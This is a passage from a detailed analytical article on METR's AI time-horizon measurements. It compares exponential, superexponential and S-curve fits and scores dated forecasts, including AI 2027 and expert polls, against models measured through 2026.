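ln h = a + b × e^(c(t + d))

When c is small, this curve is almost the same as an ordinary exponential, so it can always fit at least as well, but METR expected the extra parameters to overfit data from 12 models. METR rejected the S-curve because its early part looks exponential, and its ceiling can't be predicted without any sign of levelling off. METR still gives this reason on its time-horizon page, and adds that small differences in the data could change the fitted ceiling enormously.

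These are good reasons to use the exponential as a default, but they aren't evidence against the other curves. METR chose the simplest curve that fitted, and would have made the same choice if growth had been slightly superexponential.

### A break around 2024

Kwa and colleagues noticed that horizons grew faster among the 2024 models. They recommended that future work run a change-point test, which checks whether a line with a break fits significantly better than one without. In the revised version of their paper, the doubling time is 172 days for models since 2023 on tasks longer than a minute, compared with 207 days for the whole period. They considered this difference within the margin of error.

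Whether there was a break in the trend depends on which of METR's task suites one uses. The table gives the average doubling time, in days, over three successive periods. METR never re-measured GPT-2, so the first row uses GPT-2's original 2-second horizon in both columns.

| From | To | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (November 2023) | 216 | 256 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | 180 | 116 |
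| o1 (December 2024) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 123 | 120 |

On TH1, the doubling time falls at every step, which looks like superexponential growth. On TH1.1, it falls once, around the start of 2024, and then stays constant, which looks like a broken exponential. Almost all of the difference comes from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon more than halved in the revision.

Later models are a better test, because a superexponential curve should have risen well above a broken exponential by now. Between November 2023 and December 2024, horizons on TH1.1 doubled 3.4 times. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the leading model would have reached 40 hours in February 2026, or in June 2026 with a 5% reduction. GPT-6 Astra, whose reported horizon is about a working week, came out in September 2026, and an error of a factor of two in that horizon would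 cover the gap from June. A steady pace since the start of 2024 therefore fits best. A 10% shortening looks too strong, but a 5% one is still possible. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it joins two task suites and relies on a rounded press figure for Astra.

Noise in the human times, METR's choice of a logistic curve and the fitting mistake it corrected in March 2026 also tend to lengthen the newest 50% horizons most, which looks like acceleration. METR's practice of discarding failed human attempts has the opposite effect. The measured horizons from o1 to Opus 4.6 imply a doubling every 101 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 30% shorter, as METR's rough correction for noise suggests, the doubling time would be 115 days, the same as in 2024.

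### Moss's four curves

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) is the most direct test of the competing growth curves. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the horizons. Moss fitted both steps together, using the pass and fail results on TH1.1 for models up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

The method comes from educational testing. Each AI model has an ability score. Each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of success is

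p = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Because difficulty is tied to the logarithm of time, ability that rises in a straight line gives an exponentially growing horizon. Moss compared that line with a quadratic curve, which accelerates, a power law, which can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve. The four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and their average squared prediction errors were nearly identical, at 0.067. But their forecasts for a 50% horizon were far apart:

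| Shape of ability over time | One working month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The power law allowed growth to speed up or slow down, and its fit gave no support for slowing. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption, so the results were uninformative about the date.

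Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the curves still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that a single smooth curve struggled to follow. Moss considered fitting a line with a break at about the time of o1 but did not, partly because the fits took so long to run. The comparison therefore omits the broken line, which is the shape METR's chart looks most like.

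Moss treated the human times as exact, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table. This makes the shapes even harder to tell apart.

The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his result differed from Moss's because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates. The dispute is more about how long the horizons are than how fast they grow. Moss calculated that switching to the much shorter horizons would delay the forecast dates by roughly one to two years.

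### Fitting an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth may be about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's TH1 horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by minimising the squared error in minutes. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

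They acknowledge that the two errors are not comparable, since METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 300 squared minutes to the error, while giving GPT-4 a horizon of 14 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes adds only 27. A curve can therefore score very well on this measure even if its values for 2023 are wrong by a factor of 20.

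An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Horizons were around 100 minutes in June 2025, the fitted inflection point, so by a rough reconstruction the fitted ceiling is about three and a half hours. The 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured at 4.8 hours in December 2025, with a confidence interval that included the ceiling. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month as the preprint, started at five hours, above that ceiling.

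Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason at length, beginning with o1-preview in September 2024. If both abilities follow S-curves, the inflection points fall in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. The published trend gives about five hours for early July 2026. By then METR had measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 or more, and Astra followed at about 40.

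The levelling off did not happen when predicted, though a higher ceiling remains possible. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and acknowledged testing them only on the data used to fit them. Their underlying idea does not depend on the dates. They prove that when several such technologies multiply, with evenly spaced inflection points, progress is exponential at first, slows as each one matures and stops after the last. Under this model, sustained exponential growth would require continued breakthroughs, and curve fitting cannot show whether those will come.

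### Whether easy ground between 2 and 30 minutes made 2024 look fast

All these fits assume that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, apart from random variation. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes contradicts that assumption. They fitted one formula to 26 AI models, with a flexible curve, f, that converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty:

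log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ of human time)

The slope β and the curve f are the same for every model. The curve rises almost in a straight line except in the flat stretch, where a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

To check whether the flat stretch was real, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The curve beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's published 95% intervals.

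This matters for the 2024 speed-up because the leading models crossed that range that year. On TH1.1, the record rose from 3.6 minutes in November 2023 to 38 with o1 in December 2024. Suppose ability was rising at a steady pace that would normally double the horizon every 212 days, but doublings inside the flat stretch needed only a quarter of the usual gain in ability. The horizon would then go from 3 to 30 minutes in under six months instead of almost two years, which would look like a sharp acceleration even though the pace of AI development had not changed.

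Nguyen and Fithian do not make this argument, which is an inference from their curve, and they say they are not challenging the exponential growth. Two other findings suggest that the argument explains little of the speed-up on METR's own chart.

The first is a side effect of METR's method. METR's formula ignores the flat stretch, so its horizons do not jump as models pass through it. They closely follow Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which do not depend on how long tasks take people. The R² is 0.996, and the typical miss is about a quarter of a doubling or less. The horizon grew by 3.4 doublings between GPT-4 and o1, about one and a half more than the published trend predicts, and the flat stretch could explain at most a small part of that excess. It would distort a corrected chart more, because a horizon measured properly in human time would jump through the range.

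If growth had sped up because progress was easier at time horizons under 30 minutes, it should have slowed once models passed that point. But from o1 to Opus 4.5 the doubling time was 120 days, about the same as in 2024.

The reanalysis weakens any conclusion about the shape of the curve. Whether TH1 shows gradual acceleration or TH1.1 shows a sudden break depends on GPT-4's horizon, which is among the least certain.

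### The argument from an infinite horizon

There is also a theoretical case for superexponential growth, which Kwa and colleagues set out in an appendix. If companies eventually build an AI that succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task an expert can complete, whatever its length, its 50% time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

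A simple model of errors shows how growth could be faster than exponential. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length, so steady exponential growth requires the error rate to halve at regular intervals. But if an agent notices and repairs its mistakes, its chance of failure does not rise in proportion to the length of the task, and its horizon can grow much faster than its error rate falls. Kwa and colleagues saw some of this ability emerging in the failed runs they examined. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

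Another reason they gave to expect acceleration was that AI might speed up AI research. They thought substantial automation of that research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, roughly where Astra is now. But they also expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat.

The infinite-horizon argument implies that growth must eventually speed up, but it doesn't establish when. Horizons could keep doubling every four months for years and shoot upward only in the last few months before an AI with an infinite horizon appeared. The argument also depends on that AI being more reliable on long tasks than METR's own contractors, because an AI that only matched them would share their measured horizon of about an hour and a half.

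Using Nguyen and Fithian's curve, researchers could test whether growth is faster than exponential by measuring how difficulty rises with human time. If difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth in the horizon. If difficulty levels off for very long tasks, perhaps because a two-month project needs few skills that a one-month project does not, the same gains will produce superexponential growth. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, since many long projects require people to work together and TH1.1 has no such tasks.

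In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa called the infinite-horizon argument good but wrote that there was little data on how superexponential growth would be. He pointed to the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. One parameter in the model sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and changing it alone moves the arrival of an AI that could fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

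## Forecasts made in advance and how they scored

The competing growth curves fit the past about equally well, so forecasts made before the results came in are a better test of them. Since March 2025, forecasters have published many dated predictions of METR horizons. The best known, from the scenario *AI 2027*, was almost three doublings too high for the end of 2025. Most forecasts for the end of 2026 look about one doubling too low, even though they were well above METR's published trend.

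### Scoring

A forecaster who predicts a horizon of four hours when the true value is two is wrong by the same proportion as one who predicts one hour. The error is therefore best measured in doublings:

error = log₂(forecast / measured horizon)

A positive error means the forecast was too high. The *AI 2027* graph, for example, showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by then on its original suite, TH1, was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The error is log₂(240 / 32), or about +2.9 doublings.

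METR's measurements usually have an error of about a factor of two, or one doubling, so a forecast that misses the measured value by less than that may have been right. A forecast given as a range counts as correct if the measured value fell inside it. For a probability, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

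Nearly all the forecasters started from the same METR chart, so they were not independent. Some of them later wrote about their own mistakes, and such people are probably easier to find than those who were right and did not write about it.

### The *AI 2027* curve

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which companies fully automate coding in early 2027 and develop superintelligence by the end of that year. Its time-horizon curve is superexponential. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter in tdko's thread took it as strong evidence against the curve. He doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by the end of the year, and none did.

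Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that progress did seem slower than in the scenario, and that his own median forecast had been later than the scenario's dates. He said the curve was a simplified version of the project's forecasting model, but he thought it reasonable to judge the project on it. He also plotted paths from the full model that reached a "superhuman coder" in 2027, and argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the central path.

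The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored both versions on the pace of progress, which is the speed of real events relative to their speed in the scenario. At a pace of 0.5, changes that take one year in the scenario take two in reality. METR's 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which the project said contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model.

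The 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast, because it scores the graph the project showed its readers. The path that scored 1.04 is some evidence about the model behind the graph, but the project chose it from simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and a model that produces many paths is likely to have one close to the data. Both figures include an adjustment for METR's change of suite in January 2026. Without any adjustment, using Claude Opus 4.5's 42 minutes on TH1.1 would reduce the graph's error from 2.9 doublings to 2.5.

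#### Why the models could be behind *AI 2027* and ahead of METR's trend

Across all its quantitative predictions, the project estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which it revised to about 75% in July 2026. Yet the record-setting models of 2025 were ahead of METR's published trend.

The two comparisons use very different lines. Since 80% horizons are usually about a fifth of 50% ones, the four hours on the *AI 2027* graph correspond to a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. For the end of 2025, this gives:

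| Line or measurement | 50% horizon at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Published trend (212-day doubling time) | 2.8 h |
| GPT-5.2, the longest measured | 5.9 h |
| *AI 2027* graph, converted from 80% | about 20 h |

GPT-5.2's time horizon was about twice as long as METR's published trend projected and less than a third as long as the *AI 2027* graph projected. To follow the graph, horizons would have had to double about every 72 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, compared with every seven months on the published trend.

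The overall figure covers more than time horizons. The project graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, and averaged them by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result. The median of the individual predictions was higher, at 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much further behind. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey, AI 2025, predicted 88% on the same benchmark by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%.

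Part of the shortfall arose because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to its old one for the start of the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the project expected the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

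### Forecasts of particular models

Forecasts made a few months before a single model's release were more accurate than the *AI 2027* graph, although some were calculations of what would happen if a pattern continued.

| Forecast | When made | Kind | Forecast value | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa, leading model in April 2026 | April 2025 | point, if the fast pace held | 16 h | at least 16 h | about 0 or too low |
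| Ryan Greenblatt, GPT-5 | before August 2025 | point | 2 h 49 min | 2 h 17 min | +0.3 |
| LessWrong commenter, Claude Opus 4.5 | October 2025 | point, if a ratio held | 2 h 13 min | 4 h 49 min | −1.1 |
| METR, OpenAI's best model in April 2026 | November 2025 | upper limit | 13 h 25 min | 5.7 h | inside the limit |

Kwa's calculation, made by assuming that the recent fast pace would continue, came closest to predicting the frontier a year ahead. This supports his extrapolation only for METR's well-defined tasks, since he did not expect the pace to hold on realistic work.

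According to a commenter in tdko's thread, Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast that GPT-5's horizon would be 15 minutes less than twice o3's. Since o3's horizon was 92 minutes, his forecast was 169 minutes. His error was well within METR's measurement noise, and it almost disappears if METR's faulty tasks are left out. Redwood Research also described an eight-hour horizon as a possible fast outcome, though not as his central forecast, and that was 1.8 doublings too high.

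The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 assumed that the ratio between Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet horizons would stay the same from one generation to the next. Opus 4 had a horizon of 80 minutes and Sonnet 4 had 68, a ratio of 1.18. Multiplying Sonnet 4.5's 113 minutes by that ratio gave about 133 minutes for Opus 4.5, close to GPT-5's result. METR measured a horizon more than twice as long as the forecast. The ratio was a weak basis for a forecast because Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were within each other's error margins.

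GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best measured model in April, was far below METR's upper limit, so the limit held. But Mythos Preview exceeded the limit that same month, so it would have been too low for the industry as a whole. A company's past growth is a reasonable guide to its own next model, but a competitor may set the next record.

#### How a new suite can change the verdict

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, it changed results that forecasters had already tried to predict. GPT-5's horizon rose from the 137 minutes METR first published to 214 minutes. Greenblatt's forecast of 169 minutes was therefore 0.3 doublings too high on the old suite and 0.3 doublings too low on the new one.

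His forecast was really about the ratio between GPT-5 and o3, and it holds up better on TH1.1 when scored that way. On TH1.1, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. Twice that, less 15 minutes, is 227 minutes, which is 0.1 doublings above the new value for GPT-5. The error in the prediction that Opus 4.5 would roughly match GPT-5 also shrinks on TH1.1, from 1.1 doublings to 0.6.

A forecast stated as a multiple of an existing model's horizon is easier to score fairly, because METR can measure both models on the same tasks. A forecast in hours needs to specify the task suite, and none of the forecasts for late 2026 could specify TH2, because METR had not published it.

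### Forecasts for the end of 2026

These scores are provisional because the year is not over. They use GPT-6 Astra's reported TH2 horizon of about a working week, counted as 40 hours at 50% success. A stronger model released before January would make the low forecasts look worse and the high ones better. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the leading horizon would reach about 85 hours on 31 December.

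#### The poll of METR staff

In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longest published horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR researcher informally polled colleagues about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Twelve people answered the first question and ten the second, and about half were technical researchers. The pollster suspected that the group expected slightly faster progress than METR staff as a whole.

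The two probabilities imply a median of about 22 hours, which required three doublings from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 13 months. The forecast surprised one reader because it was far above the trend of one doubling every seven months. The median is now 0.9 doublings below Astra's 40 hours.

If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, both events happened. The Brier score is then 0.10 for the 16-hour question and 0.50 for the 32-hour one. The average is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both. But the news report's "about a working week" could also mean 30 hours, in which case the 32-hour event has not happened yet and the average improves to 0.09.

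The staff's probabilities applied only if METR reported something like its existing measure. They put the chance of that at about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. On TH1.1 the result would have been ambiguous, since METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. TH2 probably meets the condition, though its judgement tasks make it a somewhat different test.

#### A forecast that its author withdrew within weeks

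On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised the figure to 24 because growth might recently have become faster.

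Her starting point was already out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, and its horizon was about an hour longer than Opus 4.5's, but METR did not add it to the chart until 4 February. This made a difference of only about a quarter of a doubling, less than the effect of the slow growth rate.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and Cotra, who had joined METR by then, withdrew the forecast. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval was wide, and she found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, although the results were imperfect and the specifications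 unusually clear. She argued that it was implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace.

Her new guess was that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it on tasks like METR's. Compared with Astra's 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and her new guess is at least 1.3 doublings too high. If the time horizon reaches the 85 hours that the TH2 trend implies for the end of December, 100 hours would be 0.2 doublings too high.

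In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecast had looked clearly too conservative by early March. Astra's result fits the forecast slightly better, since 40 hours is exactly at the top of her 20th-to-80th percentile range. A true horizon of 30 hours would be within that range, but 60 hours would be above it. Even then, one miss would not show that the range was badly set, because a forecaster should expect one result in five to land above the 80th percentile.

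Cotra also explained why very long horizons may be inherently hard to forecast. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly easily, and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size by dividing up the work. Its horizon, measured by how long one person would need, could then rise very quickly.

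She doubted that this would work completely. Splitting a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams do. A METR colleague had suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would take to complete it. For the tasks METR had used so far, which ran to about 20 hours, a team would have taken nearly as long as one person. For longer tasks the two times could differ, and forecasting the one-person horizon would then require predicting both how well agents coordinate and how capable each one is.

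#### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median forecast for the best 80% horizon by the end of the year was about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, around the time of the survey, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The panel's forecast for December was only about 10% higher.

Panellists who answered before 8 May were forecasting a considerable increase. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 required a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the published trend. Anyone who knew Mythos Preview's result when they answered was forecasting almost no further progress.

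Press coverage of TH2 gave no 80% horizon for Astra. If Astra's 50% horizon is 5.6 times its 80% horizon, the same ratio as for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon is about seven hours and the panel's median forecast was 1.1 doublings too low. But this ratio varies a lot between models. If it is 11, as it was for Opus 4.5 on TH1, Astra's 80% horizon is 3.6 hours and the panel's median was almost exactly right. Scoring the forecast reliably requires METR's 80% value for Astra.

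Naam read METR's chart as showing about four hours for Mythos Preview at 80% success, which would mean the model had already exceeded the forecast in May. The more precise figure is 3 hours 6 minutes, just short of the forecast.

#### The scenario curves for 2026

According to the AI Futures Project, the same path that scored 1.04 for 2025 requires an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. From Opus 4.5's 42 minutes, that is more than seven doublings in 13 months, or one every 54 days. Astra's horizon of roughly seven hours would leave the path four doublings too high. The path's good score for 2025 was weak support for it, because an accelerating path can match the data in its early, slow part and still be far off a year later.

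The project also adjusted a path by hand in its newer forecasting model to match the speed of *AI 2027*. This path is even steeper, reaching a time horizon of about a working year, or some 2,000 hours, by the end of 2026. It shows what the scenario would require under the new model, not what the project expects. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, both from the project, forecast full coding automation later than the scenario does, with medians of 2029 and the early 2030s respectively.

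The table compares the forecasts with 40 hours at 50% success and, for the 80% forecasts, with the estimate of seven hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | When made | Kind | Value | Provisional error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's published trend | March 2025 | line | 9 h | −2.1 |
| METR staff poll | late 2025 | probabilities | median about 22 h | −0.9 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | median and range | 24 h (15–40 h) | −0.7, at the edge of the range |
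| Cotra, revised | after 20 February 2026 | lower limit | over 100 h | at least +1.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | median | 3.4 h at 80% | about −1.1 |
| AI Futures Project, central path | April 2025 model | point | 120 h at 80% | about +4.1 |

Extending METR's trend would have given the worst of the low forecasts, though METR did not present it as a firm prediction. The staff poll and Cotra's January median were about two and a half times the trend's value and still look too low. Forecasters had accepted that growth was faster than the long-run average, but they heavily discounted the faster pace.

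Naam reported that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that figure referred to 50% success, which Naam did not specify, it is within half a doubling of the 40-hour horizon that Faisal reported for Astra. Todd was estimating the present, which is much easier than forecasting a year ahead. But because he used different evidence, his agreement with the new suite is some evidence that the 40-hour result is not just an artefact of that suite.

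### Forecasts that growth would slow

Several forecasters expected horizons to fall back to the seven-month trend or below. Cole Wyeth wrote in tdko's thread in the summer of 2025 that models would fall behind even the seven-month trend before reaching tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that range in February 2026, well above the trend, so his forecast was clearly wrong.

In another online exchange, a forecaster who expected superhuman AI coders by about mid-2028 proposed a test to a sceptic, which was whether the best time horizon a year later would be at least four times as long, equivalent to doubling every six months, or would level off. By METR's central estimates, every model that set a record in 2025 was followed within a year by one with a horizon at least four times as long. The margin was small for GPT-5, whose horizon was 3.6 hours. Its successor needed a horizon of 14.3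 hours, and Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours.

Forecasts that assumed a moderate pace were also too low. One LessWrong writer expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months over the following year or two, and thought a somewhat shorter one quite likely. Starting from GPT-5, a 5.5-month doubling time gives a horizon of 18 hours in September 2026, 1.1 doublings below Astra's. Another commenter extrapolated the slower growth between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and got eight hours for September 2026, 2.3 doublings below Astra's. Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours seven months before that date.

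The most developed argument for a slowdown was a LessWrong post of February 2026, published after METR released TH1.1. The author attributed the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning. Companies had rapidly increased their spending on it from a small base, which improved their models without a matching rise in total computing costs. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.5 months produces horizons about ten times as long as a doubling time of seven months, so the models had gained the equivalent of two extra years of progress at the slower rate.

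He expected the effect to be temporary, because once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of a company's computing budget, the company can no longer increase it tenfold without multiplying the whole budget. His chart showed growth returning to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026, though he acknowledged that AI might speed up research enough to make growth faster instead.

By a rough calculation, his chart implied that the leading horizon would reach about 23 hours in early September. This assumes that it started from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours and that the doubling time lengthened steadily from 3.5 months at the start of 2026 to seven months at the end. If the doubling time had stayed at 3.5 months, the horizon would have reached 33 hours. Astra's 40 hours is 0.8 doublings above the first estimate and 0.3 above the second.

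The evidence so far therefore favours a steady pace, but it differs from the slowing path by less than the error of a single measurement. The paths separate quickly from here. If Astra's horizon is right and growth continues at 3.5 months per doubling, the leading horizon will pass 160 hours around the beginning of April 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would not get there until November. The author allowed until 2027 for the slowdown, so his forecast remains open, but the slowdown is already later than his chart showed.

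## Whether other benchmarks show the same change of pace

METR's trend is based on one collection of tasks, and much of the argument about the later models is about which tasks METR chose and how long they take people. If the leading models started improving faster in 2024, tests that METR did not design should show it too, and Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and the UK government's cybersecurity tests both do. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic suggests a further acceleration since October 2025, although outsiders can check only part of its evidence.

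### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch uses item-response theory, the method Moss applied to METR's data, so it can score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. If GPT-4 and o1 were both tested on one group of benchmarks, and o1 and a 2026 model on another, Epoch can put all three on one scale.

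Epoch's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score went from growing about 8 points a year to about 15.

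The size of the ECI acceleration depends on some weak early scores. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 for this comparison and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Even GPT-4's score of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The next table uses Epoch AI's later list of record scores to show how uneven the change was (rough arithmetic from the first and last model in each period):

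| From | To | Best score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 126.2 to 127.6 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | o1-mini (September 2024) | 127.6 to 136.6 | 21 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 15 |

The best score barely moved for a year after GPT-4, and METR's time horizons were also nearly flat during 2023. The score then jumped with the first reasoning models and has risen steadily since. Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The pace since 2024 is much more certain than the ratio of 1.9 between the later and earlier paces, because placing the break at the end of a flat stretch makes the earlier pace look slow.

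Until autumn 2026, the steady rise was also evidence against superexponential growth, in which the annual gain would have increased. Then Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Globaia. At 14 points a year the record would have been about 168, so the model was about five months ahead of that pace. Globaia left open whether this was a one-off or the start of faster growth.

### Five index points for one doubling

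Epoch's scores and METR's horizons rise at rates that give a convenient rule of thumb. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR's 80% horizon for leading models has doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, leaving out Claude Mythos Preview. That is 2.9 doublings a year. Over the same period the index gained 14 to 15 points a year, so each doubling corresponds to about five points:

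80% horizon of model B = 80% horizon of model A × 2^((score of B − score of A) / 5)

The rule makes sense if equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors, as they do when difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Under this rule, METR's published trend of one doubling every seven months equals about 8.6 index points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of the pace before April 2024. The pace since then matches a doubling every four months.

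The rule often fails for individual models. o3 scored 147.1 on the index and Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0. By the rule, o3's 80% horizon should be about 1.75 times as long, but METR measured about 20 minutes for both. GPT-5.4 scored 1.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, but its 50% horizon was less than half as long.

These errors matter because the rule is most tempting where METR has no measurement. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 12.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 42 minutes on TH1.1. The table shows what the rule implies for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 if a doubling is worth four, five or six points:

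| Points per doubling | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 h | 45 h |
| 5 | 4.0 h | 20 h |
| 6 | 3.0 h | 11 h |

A small error in the conversion rate changes the Fable 5 result by a factor of two and the Fable 5.2 result by a factor of four. Starting from the 27 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.5 on the original suite would also reduce every value in the table by about a third. These horizons aren't evidence that METR's trend continued after April 2026, because they are calculated by assuming that it did.

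### The cyber-task horizon

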